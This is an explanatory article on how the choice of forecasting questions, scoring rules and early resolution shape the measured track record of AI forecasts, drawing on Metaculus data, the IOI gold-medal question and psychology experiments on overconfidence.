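# How the choice of questions shapes the track record of AI forecasts

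## How AI forecasts become a record of errors

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities, dates or quantities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as when a system will pass an exam, how high it will score, or how soon machines could do most paid work. For a long time people made these forecasts informally, with vague targets, and hardly anyone tracked their accuracy. Forecasting platforms, tournaments and surveys now ask precise questions, collect numerical answers and compare them with what happened. The differences between forecasts and outcomes on resolved questions form a record of errors, which people consult when deciding how far to trust forecasts of future events.

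Every such record depends on a question set, meaning the questions that a platform, tournament or survey asked its forecasters. If someone had chosen different questions, the same forecasters might have looked more cautious, bolder or more accurate. Following one question from start to finish helps show where these choices are made.

### The life of a question

In February 2022 the AI company DeepMind published a preprint on AlphaCode, a system it described as about as good as the median human in programming competitions. An obvious next question was when a system would match the best humans. On 13 September 2022 Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of volunteers, opened a question of this kind, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022). It refers to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual programming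 competition for secondary-school pupils in which roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

Any logged-in user of Metaculus can propose a question, but moderators pick and edit the best submissions before anyone can forecast on them. They try to approve only as many as forecasters can give proper attention. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for a notable topic and for resolution criteria that leave little room for discretion. Moderators normally reject a question if settling it would take staff more than about 15 minutes. The guidelines also use a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the criteria came true? One of their examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, which people would love to know but have no procedure for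 settling.

The olympiad question passes easily because the contest supplies most of the procedure. The AI system gets five hours for each set of three problems, up to 50 submissions and no internet access. It must attempt the most recent olympiad without having seen the problems beforehand. Forecasters spread probability over possible dates, and Metaculus combined their answers into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

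In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that their o3 model scored 395.64 out of 600 points on the six problems of the 2024 olympiad, within the limit of 50 submissions. The gold threshold was about 360. Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, apparently because of that result. That was 298 days before the community's last median forecast of 28 November 2025. The community had given the milestone only a 25% chance of arriving by 1 March 2025.

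The question's limit on submissions made a large difference. An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, had scored 213 points on the same problems with 50 submissions and 362.14 with 10,000, just over the gold threshold. If the question's author had allowed unlimited submissions, the milestone would probably have been reached in 2024, and the forecasters would have looked even slower to anticipate it.

### Three ways to ask

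The olympiad question is a date question: it asks when an event will happen, and the answer is a day on the calendar.

A deadline question asks whether an event will happen by a stated date. Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money and a contract's price serves as a probability, ran one on the same milestone under the same rules. That question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, had a deadline at the start of 2025 and resolved NO about a month before the event. The same question with a deadline one year later resolved YES.

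The answer to a numeric question is a quantity. For this contest, such a question could be "What is the highest score that any AI system will have achieved on the 2024 olympiad problems, within 50 submissions, by the end of February 2025?" A forecaster who answered 300 would have been about 96 points too low if o3's score was the highest by then.

Many questions never get a clean answer. Metaculus can annul a question when events overturn one of its assumptions or when its rules don't cover what happened, and it does not score annulled questions. It annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans* at making Metaculus forecasts, for which the community's median had been August 2032. Other questions stay open for years and add nothing to the record while they are pending. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which concerns the International Mathematical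 Olympiad, was still pending in August 2025, more than four years after it opened.

A date question can also resolve without producing a date. Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players*, about a strategy video game, had a range that ended on 30 November 2023. The event had not happened by then, so the question resolved as "above upper bound", which is not enough to calculate an error in days. By the end, the community gave this outcome a probability of 84.9%, so it would be wrong to count the question as a failure to foresee slow progress.

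### Scores, and what they leave out

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not. The score on one question is

(p − o)²

and the score on a question set is the average over its questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, which is why people use 0.25 as the mark of knowing nothing.

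Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasters are well calibrated at 20% if about a fifth of the events they give that probability happen. One cannot check this on a single question. Perfect calibration also doesn't guarantee a perfect Brier score. A forecaster who gives 20% to a set of events, of which 20% happen, will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. In general, the expected score of a perfectly calibrated forecast with probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the events become more predictable.

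A Brier score reflects the questions as well as the forecasters. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus scored the platform's community prediction on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and got 0.207, which critics had called close to chance. They replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, do worse than 0.207 on any question whose probability lies between about 30% and 70%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on the same 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. Their reply is a fair defence against the charge of guessing, but it is not evidence that the community was well calibrated.

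The Brier score also loses the direction of an error, because squaring removes the sign, and this gap matters more for correcting forecasts. A forecaster who gave 20% to an AI advance that happened and one who gave 80% to an advance that did not both score 0.64, although the first expected too little progress and the second too much. A signed forecast error keeps the direction. It is the outcome minus the forecast, with the sign chosen so that a positive error means AI progress was faster than forecast.

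| Forecast | Did the event happen? | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | yes | 0.64 | +0.8 |
| 20% | no | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 80% | yes | 0.04 | +0.2 |
| 80% | no | 0.64 | −0.8 |

Suppose two forecasters each answer ten deadline questions about AI milestones, and five of the ten milestones arrive in time. One said 20% throughout and the other 80%. Both have a Brier score of 0.34. The mean signed error is +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second, and anyone who wanted to correct their next forecasts would have to push them in opposite directions. (The signed error has a blind spot of its own, since large errors in both directions can cancel to zero. It complements the Brier score and cannot replace it.)

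For a positive error to mean faster progress than forecast, the order of subtraction has to depend on the question. On a date question, the error is the forecast date minus the actual date, which gives +298 days for the olympiad. On a numeric question, it is the outcome minus the forecast if a higher number means more progress, as with a test score, and the forecast minus the outcome if a higher number means less, as with the cost of reaching a given performance.

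Platforms often score date questions in ways that hide the direction too. Metaculus gave its community a baseline score of 4.2 on the olympiad question. Metaculus designed that score so that anything above zero beats chance, and nobody could tell from 4.2 whether the event came early or late. The continuous ranked probability score, which Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred used for date and numeric questions, is easier to connect with the signed error. It treats a date forecast as a long row of deadline forecasts, one for each day x in the range. If F(x) is the probability that the event happens by day x, and 1(x) equals 1 from the day of the event onwards and 0 before it, the score is

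∫ (F(x) − 1(x))² dx

with the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is just the Brier score averaged over all deadlines. Now measure x in days, drop the square and reverse the subtraction. If all the probability lies inside the range, the integral of 1(x) − F(x) equals the mean forecast date minus the actual date. That is the signed error again, here with the mean of the forecast in place of its median.

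In the olympiad case, two forecasts produced errors in opposite directions. At one point the price on Manifold's "before 2025" contract implied a 40% chance, and the contract resolved NO, giving a signed error of −0.4, which means progress was slower than forecast. On the Metaculus date question, progress was 298 days faster than forecast. The two groups of forecasters were different and answered at different times, but they need not have disagreed. Any probability above zero produces a negative error if the deadline falls before the event, and any probability below 100% produces a positive error if the deadline falls after it. A single deadline question therefore gives almost no evidence of whether forecasters lean towards caution or boldness. Only an average over many questions can show that, and the choice of deadlines affects the average.

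### From past errors to transformative AI

People care about these records mostly because of transformative AI, an event that none of the records include. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, trace the term to the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters who want something measurable often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. Karnofsky's definition concerns effects on the world, so a system could win every olympiad without meeting it.

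Since nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI before the event, the tempting move is to borrow the errors from questions that have resolved. This is recalibration: changing a new forecast in the light of the errors of earlier ones. In its simplest form, one takes past date questions and computes for each the ratio

r = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

counting both from the day of the forecast. If milestones have typically arrived in a fraction r of the forecast time, one multiplies the new forecast time by r. With r = 0.6, a forecast of 20 years becomes 12. If milestones have tended to come late, r is above 1 and the new forecast gets longer.

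The ratio r, the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, depends heavily on when the forecast is read. In December 2024 Metaculus showed a community median of 25 February 2026 for the olympiad gold. Counting from the middle of that month, the forecast wait was about 437 days and the actual wait about 50, so r is roughly 0.11. If forecasters had given the same median on the day the question opened in 2022, the forecast wait would have been 1,261 days and the actual wait 874, so r would be 0.69. The forecast misses by 387 days in both cases, but the first ratio would shrink a 20-year forecast to a little over two years and the second to about fourteen. Nobody should recalibrate from one question, but an average of such ratios also depends on when each forecast is read, so whoever computes it has to report those dates.

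Even a well-measured r is useful only if errors on the scored questions resemble the error on the event one wants to forecast. This transfer assumption is demanding for transformative AI, because the ratio has to carry over from contests and test scores to effects on whole economies, and usually from waits of a few years to much longer ones. Sarma and colleagues doubt that forecasting skill carries over so readily, since a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named test by a given year but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Even Metaculus's own analysts conceded that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any specific one. Whether recalibration is useful despite these doubts depends on the actual records.

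Another objection to the records is that people write questions about milestones that they find salient, that seem near enough to be worth asking about, and that somebody will be able to check. If so, the errors on those questions may not represent errors about AI in general, and r would describe the habits of question writers as much as the pace of the technology. The Metaculus guidelines support part of this objection. Metaculus asks for notable topics and quick resolution, although it also lists forecasts ten or more years out among its main interests. But the objection combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the questions are a selected sample of all those that people could have asked. The second is that this selection changed the measured error in a particular direction and by an amount that matters.

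## How the choice of questions shifts the average error

The choice of questions shifts the average error only if a question's chance of entering the record is correlated with the error that forecasters make on it. Suppose someone lists every question about AI that forecasters could be asked, sorts the list alphabetically and asks every third question. The record leaves out two thirds of the list, but its mean error should be close to the mean for the whole list, because forecasters have no reason to be more cautious about questions that begin with one letter than with another.

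### The covariance identity

Let eᵢ be the signed error on possible question i, positive if progress was faster than forecast. Let πᵢ be the question's selection probability, the chance that somebody writes it, that forecasters answer it, and that it resolves and gets a score. (The letter π has nothing to do with circles here.)

If there are many possible questions, the number that end up in the record will be close to the sum of all the πᵢ, and their errors will add up to roughly the sum of all the πᵢeᵢ. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the recorded mean error. With E[ ] standing for an average over all possible questions,

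recorded mean = E[πe] / E[π]

The covariance of π and e measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together, and its definition is Cov(π, e) = E[πe] − E[π]E[e]. Solving for E[πe] and dividing by E[π] gives

recorded mean − true mean = Cov(π, e) / E[π]

where the true mean is E[e], the average error over all possible questions. If selection probability and error are uncorrelated, the right-hand side is zero, however few questions reach the record.

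The formula doesn't include the number of questions. If a platform doubles its question set but selects questions the same way, it reduces the random scatter in its mean error but does not reduce the bias.

In an invented example, there are three kinds of AI milestone, A, B and C, with 300 possible questions about each. Milestones of kind A arrive a year earlier than forecast, and those of kinds B and C arrive half a year later than forecast.

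| Kind | Error (years) | Selection probability | Questions in the record | Sum of their errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.6 | 180 | +180 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | −30 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | −15 |

The true mean error is (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0, so the forecasts are neither early nor late on average. The record holds 270 questions whose errors add up to +135 years, so the recorded mean is +0.5 years. The identity gives the same result, since Cov(π, e) / E[π] = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. Anyone who trusted this record would move all new forecasts half a year earlier. That would double the error on kind C, where forecasters already expected the milestones half a year too soon.

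Uneven selection can also leave the mean error unchanged. If the three probabilities are instead 0.3, 0.6 and 0, nobody asks about kind C, and the record has 90 questions of kind A and 180 of kind B. Their errors cancel, so the recorded mean is 0, the same as the true mean, even though the record omits a third of the field.

The covariance between selection and error is zero if the person choosing questions looks only at features that forecasters can also see, such as the topic or the deadline, and if the forecasters' errors average zero for every combination of those features. This holds whatever the chooser prefers. Asking only about programming contests, for example, causes no bias if forecasters' errors on those questions average zero. Bias can arise only if the selection follows something that forecasters misjudge or something that becomes known only after they have answered.

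### Which questions count as possible

The identity compares a record with "all possible questions", which have no agreed definition. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems receive a score) can supply thousands of questions, such as whether the best score will pass 50%, 51% or 52% by June, July or August. The errors on these questions would be closely related, because the answers all depend on how the best score changes over time. The true mean, and therefore the bias, depends on whether they are counted as one question or as thousands.

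The invented example avoided this problem by making the three kinds of question equally common. If kind A instead made up half of the 900 possible questions, and kinds B and C a quarter each, the true mean would be +0.25. The bias would shrink from +0.5 to +0.25, even with the same forecasts, outcomes and 270 recorded questions.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty long ago. Egon Brunswik wanted to study perception in a fair sample of everyday situations, while his colleagues used a few artificial ones in the laboratory. Hoffrage and Hertwig recount that he had someone interrupt a woman and ask what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. This method samples only the things she notices, so it is already selective. In 1944 Brunswik conceded that the resulting sample might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but insisted that it was more representative and more varied than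 any laboratory design could be.

A claim of bias can be checked only if it names the population of questions against which bias is measured. AI forecasts have no equivalent of daily life from which to sample questions, so the best one can do is name a narrower population, such as all the benchmarks on which AI developers reported results in a given year, and measure bias relative to that. People can still argue about whether it is the right population, but the measured bias will be a definite number.

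### Milestones that look near

In the invented example, the choice of questions made forecasters look too cautious. The common practice of asking about milestones that seem close can have the opposite effect.

Waiting times differ by factors more than by fixed numbers of years, so it is natural to work on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 years to 10 is about as big a step as going from 10 to 30. Suppose the true waiting times of possible milestones form a bell curve on this scale, centred on 10 years. A question writer judges how far away each milestone is, and the judgement contains random noise with the same spread as the true waiting times. Half the variation in the judgements is then real and half is noise. The best estimate of the true wait lies halfway, on the log scale, between the judgement and the centre of 10 years:

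typical true wait = √(10 × judged wait)

A milestone judged 3 years away typically takes √30, or about 5.5 years. One judged 30 years away typically takes √300, or about 17.

Choosing questions by how far away a writer places the milestone shifts the average error because of regression to the mean. Some milestones placed 3 years away really are that close, while others are further off and the writer has underestimated the time. This second group is large because many more milestones are near 10 years away than near 3. The milestones placed furthest away are, on average, closer than the writer estimates.

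If the platform asks only about near milestones and forecasters answer "3 years", the mean error is negative, so progress looks slower than forecast and the forecasters look too bold. Over all possible milestones, however, their errors average zero on the log scale. Recalibrating from the near milestones would make longer forecasts worse. The ratio r, actual wait divided by forecast wait, is about 1.8 among the near milestones. Applying this ratio to a 30-year forecast gives 55 years, while the model gives 17.

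This result assumes that forecasters share the question writer's noise and don't correct for it. Either assumption could fail. If their errors are unrelated to the writer's, their answers on the "3-year" milestones will centre on about 5.5 years and the bias disappears. If they share half of the noise (measured as variance) and the rest is their own, their answers will centre on about 4 years, and a smaller bias remains in the same direction. The bias also disappears if they share all the noise but know about this effect and lengthen their estimates to correct for it.

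Question writers and forecasters probably share some of the noise, because they read the same announcements and often belong to the same community, but the algebra doesn't determine how much. The size of the noise also affects r. If the noise is half as widely spread as the true waiting times, a milestone judged 3 years away takes about 3.8 years, and r falls to about 1.3.

### Where selection happens

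Apparent nearness is only one of the filters a possible question must pass before it is scored. Someone has to care about the topic, the milestone has to seem near enough to be worth asking about, the outcome has to be checkable, forecasters have to choose to answer, and the question has to resolve. The selection probability π is the product of the chances of passing each filter, given that the question has passed the earlier ones. Each filter can have its own correlation with the error, and these correlations can add up or cancel. Showing that one filter raises the mean error therefore doesn't establish whether all the filters together raise or lower it.

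Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions on forecasting platforms tend to cover topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. The paper is about testing language models as forecasters, but those tests often use questions from platforms where people forecast. In AI, interest tends to follow success. The olympiad question, for example, came seven months after DeepMind's preprint on AlphaCode. Choosing questions this way raises the recorded error if forecasters underestimate how long a run of progress will last, and lowers it if they overestimate.

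The distortion is more severe when people write the questions after the events. To test a model quickly, researchers sometimes turn news reports into questions that someone could have asked earlier. News reports mostly concern things that happened, and the questions drawn from them are often far too specific. Paleka and colleagues found one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a specific block of a specific Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimated, though they called the judgement subjective, that over 90% of the questions in that data set were ones nobody would have asked before the event. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by picking up on such patterns.

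Metaculus prefers questions that its staff can settle quickly, which favours questions about contests and benchmarks because these come with a scoring method. Developers can use the same method to find out quickly whether a change to their system helped, so progress may well be faster on tasks that are easy to check than on others. This would not bias the record if forecasters allowed for it. But if they based their forecasts on AI progress in general and forgot that the questions covered its most measurable part, the result would be positive errors.

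Platforms usually let forecasters choose their questions, and the scoring can reward them for choosing in particular ways. Suppose a forecaster wants a low average Brier score and her current average is p(1 − p), with p below one half. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that she should skip every event whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly.

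If an event has probability q and a forecaster states q, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which rises as q moves towards 50%. If her current average is p(1 − p), any question with q between p and 1 − p is therefore expected to worsen it. Suppose she has averaged 0.16 over ten questions, which corresponds to p = 0.2, and knows that another event has a 40% chance. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.24 and would be expected to raise her average to about 0.167. A forecast strictly between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever happened, because even the better of the two possible scores is above 0.16.

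Some platforms use a relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's own. This removes much of the penalty for answering hard questions but penalizes answering questions on which the crowd is already confident. If the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows is impossible, her answer of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025 on the scale used above. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering this question would usually worsen their average.

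Adding scores up can reverse the incentive. CSET-Foretell, another forecasting platform, summed relative scores, so a forecaster who knew nothing should have copied the crowd's average and never left a question blank. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that under the points system Metaculus used in 2021, someone who copied the community median on every question might reach the top 100 within a few months.

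Skipping questions mostly changes the Brier score and leaves the mean signed error alone. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give 10% on half of her questions and 50% on the other half. If she answers all of them, her expected Brier score is 0.17. If she skips the 50% questions, it drops to 0.09. Her expected mean signed error is zero either way, because calibrated forecasts are right on average at every probability. The covariance in the identity is therefore zero when e is the signed error, but not when the squared error replaces it. A forecaster can get a flattering Brier score by choosing questions carefully, but a lean towards caution or boldness needs some other cause.

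The theorem describes an incentive but doesn't show how many forecasters act on it. The incentive should affect a community forecast less than an individual's score, since others will usually still answer a question that some people skip.

**Resolution.** The last filter depends on the outcomes, so it can make even perfectly calibrated forecasters look biased. A question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test language models, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. Questions about AI milestones that resolve early usually do so because the milestone has been reached. Early-resolution bias, the overcounting of events that have already happened, therefore tends to make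 AI progress look faster than forecast.

### Experiments with quiz questions

The choice of questions could shift a measured error in these ways, but it is hard to test whether it does so for AI forecasts, because no one can rerun the record with different questions. Psychologists could run that test with general-knowledge questions.

By 1991, researchers had spent about fifteen years documenting overconfidence. In the standard experiment, people answered questions with two options and stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their average confidence usually exceeded the share of correct answers, and neither warnings nor rewards made much difference. Most researchers looked for the cause in how people think, but in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) looked for it in how the questions were chosen.

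On one account, people answer general-knowledge questions with rules of thumb and know fairly well how often each rule works. In West Germany, for example, a city with a team in the top football league was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. Someone who relies on this rule and reports 91% confidence will be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers prefer questions that mislead people. They might ask whether New York or Rome lies farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but not whether Berlin or Rome does, because the answer is obvious. If a quiz writer were five times as likely to pick an exception to the football rule as an ordinary pair, someone who followed the rule with 91% confidence would be right only 67% of the time.

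Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. They added 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered both sets. On the general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7% but only 52.9% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points. On the city pairs, their confidence averaged 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, so they were underconfident by 0.9 points. When the students said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on the city pairs.

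In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh random sample of 21 cities, overconfidence was 15.4 points on the quiz questions and 2.8 on the city pairs. In 1994, Peter Juslin, a psychologist at Uppsala University, also found overconfidence close to zero in representative samples of questions. He blamed the usual finding of overconfidence on the informal way experimenters picked questions from almanacs.

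The two question sets at Konstanz differed in subject as well as selection, since one was entirely about cities. The researchers therefore picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions one for one in difficulty. The students were about as overconfident on these as on the general-knowledge questions, so the subject was not the cause. This check is limited, though, because choosing questions that many people got wrong, when their confidence was no lower, is almost certain to produce overconfidence. It proves that selection can produce the effect, but not that quiz writers had selected questions in this way.

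After every 50 questions, the same students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz questions their estimates were only about one too low, even though they had been overconfident about the individual answers. On the random city pairs they underestimated their score by about nine out of 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation was that people know from experience how they tend to do on quizzes, and they apply this knowledge to any set of questions that looks like a quiz, even if the questions were not selected the way quiz questions are. Similarly, a correction factor for AI forecasts that was learned from platform questions could be badly wrong for questions chosen differently.

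#### Difficulty and random error

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier. Researchers already knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the students had answered 72% of the random pairs correctly, against 53% of the other set. Griffin and Tversky also reported overconfidence on comparisons between American states, where people answered 68% of questions correctly about population, 51% about voting rates and 49% about education. If people are overconfident on hard questions that nobody picked for being misleading, selection cannot fully explain overconfidence.

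Other critics, including Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, pointed to random error. Reports of confidence are noisy, and on a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is just guessing can only err upwards. Noise alone therefore makes people look overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, with the switch at about 75% correct. Chance also affects which sets look hard. If people happen to do badly on a set, their low score makes the set look difficult and makes them look overconfident, because both measures use that score. This argument weakens the claim that the mind has a built-in overconfidence bias at least as much as it weakens the claim about selection.

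In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared 95 samples of selected questions with 35 samples that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population. Average confidence was the same in both groups, but the share of correct answers differed.

| Question set | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Konstanz experiment, quiz questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
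| First Konstanz experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second Konstanz experiment, quiz questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Second Konstanz experiment, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| Review of 2000, selected samples | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Review of 2000, representative samples | 73% | 72% | 1 |

To address the objection about difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared only samples on which people got less than 70% right, and matched selected and representative samples by their share of correct answers. Overconfidence was 10 points in the selected samples and 5 in the representative ones, each with a margin of about 2 points. The critics were therefore partly right, because hard questions bring some overconfidence even when researchers draw them at random. The other 5 points in the selected samples are associated with selection.

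Matching on difficulty may remove too much, because selection is supposed to work by making a quiz harder than it seems. The unmatched gap of 8 points includes too much, because it also counts the effects of noise on sets that are merely hard. A fair estimate seems to be between 5 and 8 points, but it comes from comparing different studies, and the reviewers were themselves a party to the dispute. They also tried to remove the effects of random error from 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. They then found no statistically reliable link between difficulty and overconfidence, but warned that mistakes can accumulate when several corrections are combined.

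The quiz experiments show that the choice of questions can shift the average error, but they are a weaker guide to AI forecasts. They measure whether people are too sure of their answers, not whether they expect too much or too little progress. A quiz writer also knows the answers, and so can choose misleading questions. In a 1987 study, David Ronis and Frank Yates asked people about general knowledge and about the results of upcoming basketball games. The games were harder to get right, yet people were less overconfident about them. Gigerenzer and colleagues explained that nobody could have picked the games for being misleading without knowing the results in advance.

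People who write AI questions before the outcome is known are in the same position as those who asked about the basketball games. They can't fill a question set with milestones that they know will surprise everyone. Their choices can shift the mean error in only two ways. They may misjudge the same things as the forecasters, or the shift may arise after the questions open, because forecasters choose which ones to answer and some resolve while others stay pending.

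## Metaculus questions about when AI milestones will arrive

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gathered all 259 questions about AI on Metaculus to see whether the community had expected too much progress or too little. Only 64 had resolved in a form he could use: 7 date questions, 41 deadline questions and 16 numeric ones. For each question, he used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way between the question's opening and closing dates. This counted every question once and avoided forecasts from the final days, when the answer is often obvious.

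The date questions make the forecasters look far too cautious. Six of the seven milestones arrived before the median forecast date. Five of those six also came before the 25th percentile, the date by which the community gave the event only a one-in-four chance of happening. With good forecasts, about half of all events should come before the median date and about a quarter before the 25th percentile.

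Those fractions hold for a whole question set, though, and Dillon's set had 41 date questions. The other 34 were still pending, and most of the 41 were about the distant future. A milestone that the community expected in 2040 could be in a 2021 record only if it arrived almost twenty years early. If it was going to arrive on time or late, its question would stay open, as the one about an open-source gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad did for years.

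### Perfect forecasts that look too cautious

Early-resolution bias of this kind doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Suppose there are 100 milestones, and each has the same chance of arriving in every year that it is still pending, with an average wait of 10 years. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival within t years is

1 − e^(−t/10)

Suppose also that the forecasters know this and state exactly these probabilities. Their median forecast for every milestone is 6.9 years, because half of the milestones arrive within that time.

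After three years, about 26 of the 100 milestones have arrived, all before the forecast median of 6.9 years and about 25 of them before the 25th percentile of 2.9 years. Anyone who scored only the resolved questions would conclude that these perfect forecasters had badly underestimated how fast the milestones would arrive.

The mean forecast of 10 years shows the size of the error more clearly, because the errors on all 100 milestones average zero. The 26 early arrivals took only 1.4 years on average, so their mean error is +8.6 years. For them, the ratio r of actual to forecast wait is 0.14, and recalibrating with it would shrink a 20-year forecast to less than three years.

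| Years since the forecasts | Milestones that have arrived | Share of these that beat their median | Their mean error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 100% | +8.6 |
| 10 | 63 | 79% | +5.8 |
| 30 | 95 | 53% | +1.6 |

The bias fades slowly as the remaining milestones arrive. Even after 30 years, three times the average wait, the resolved questions still make milestones appear to arrive more than a year and a half earlier than forecast. The covariance between selection and error is large here because the selection probability depends directly on the outcome. After three years, it is 1 for milestones that arrived within that time and 0 for all others.

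### Counting the pending questions

To avoid this problem, we can compare the number of milestones that have arrived with the number that the forecasts implied would have arrived by now. In the example, the forecasters expected 26 arrivals within three years and got 26, so the apparent caution disappears. Dillon made the same kind of comparison for all 41 date questions. He grouped them by the probability the community had given that the event would happen by the time of his study, then counted how many events in each group had happened.

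He had only the quartiles of each forecast, so he knew which probability band each question fell in but not where in the band. Multiplying the number of questions in each band by the band's lowest and highest probabilities gives a range for the expected number of events.

| Forecast chance of arrival by mid-2021 | Questions | Expected arrivals | Actual arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
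| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The seven arrivals fall near the bottom of the range of 5.75 to 16 expected arrivals. At the lower limit, the community expected 1.25 too few milestones. At the upper limit, fewer than half of the expected milestones arrived. Judged by the seven resolved questions alone, these forecasters seemed much too cautious. The count doesn't support that conclusion, but it is not enough to show whether they were about right or too bold.

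Most of the range's width comes from the 30 questions in the lowest band, where some chances were probably below 1% and others above 20%. For the other 11 questions, the community expected between 5.75 and 8.5 milestones to arrive, and only four did. Dillon thought that forecasters were, if anything, somewhat too confident that things would happen.

Eleven questions is a very small sample, however. If every probability was at the bottom of its band and the outcomes were independent, four or fewer milestones would arrive about 20% of the time. Dillon also noticed comments under one question in the top band arguing that its milestone had arrived. If those comments are right, the count is five, and five or fewer would arrive about 43% of the time.

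### Deadline and numeric questions

The 41 deadline questions had shorter horizons, all under a year, with a median of 77 days. The community's median probabilities add up to about 17.5 expected events, but only 11 occurred. The mean signed error is therefore about −0.16, meaning progress was slower than forecast.

The Brier score gave no hint of this. The community scored 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would have expected 0.2032. For one question with probability p and outcome o, the difference between the actual score and the expected one is

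(p − o)² − p(1 − p) = (o − p)(1 − 2p)

If an event doesn't happen, o − p is negative, which lowers the score when p is below 50% and raises it when p is above 50%. So when fewer events happen than forecast, forecasters get better scores on the unlikely events and worse scores on the likely ones. Across Dillon's questions, these two effects almost exactly cancelled.

Dillon calculated that if the community's median probabilities were right and the outcomes were independent, there was only a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer events would occur. When he used the probabilities of a forecaster at the 25th percentile, who expected 13.65 events, the chance rose to 25%.

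He warned that the outcomes were probably not independent, since a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many questions at once. Even a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of outcomes would roughly triple the variance of the total, and 11 or fewer events would then occur about 12% of the time.

The outcomes of the 16 numeric questions split evenly, with eight on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side. This is only a rough measure of speed, because Dillon treated "faster" and "worse for safety" as the same direction. The misses were large, however. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell between the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles, when about eight should have. Both were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extending a trend.

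Some forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. Performance on one task did not improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. In another case, a system met the technical specification, but the question also required its developers to submit the result to a journal, and they had not. Demand from bitcoin miners raised the price of graphics processors, which made the forecast on a hardware question less accurate. An outcome slower than forecast can therefore mean that researchers worked on something else, or that a system's developers did not meet a publication requirement.

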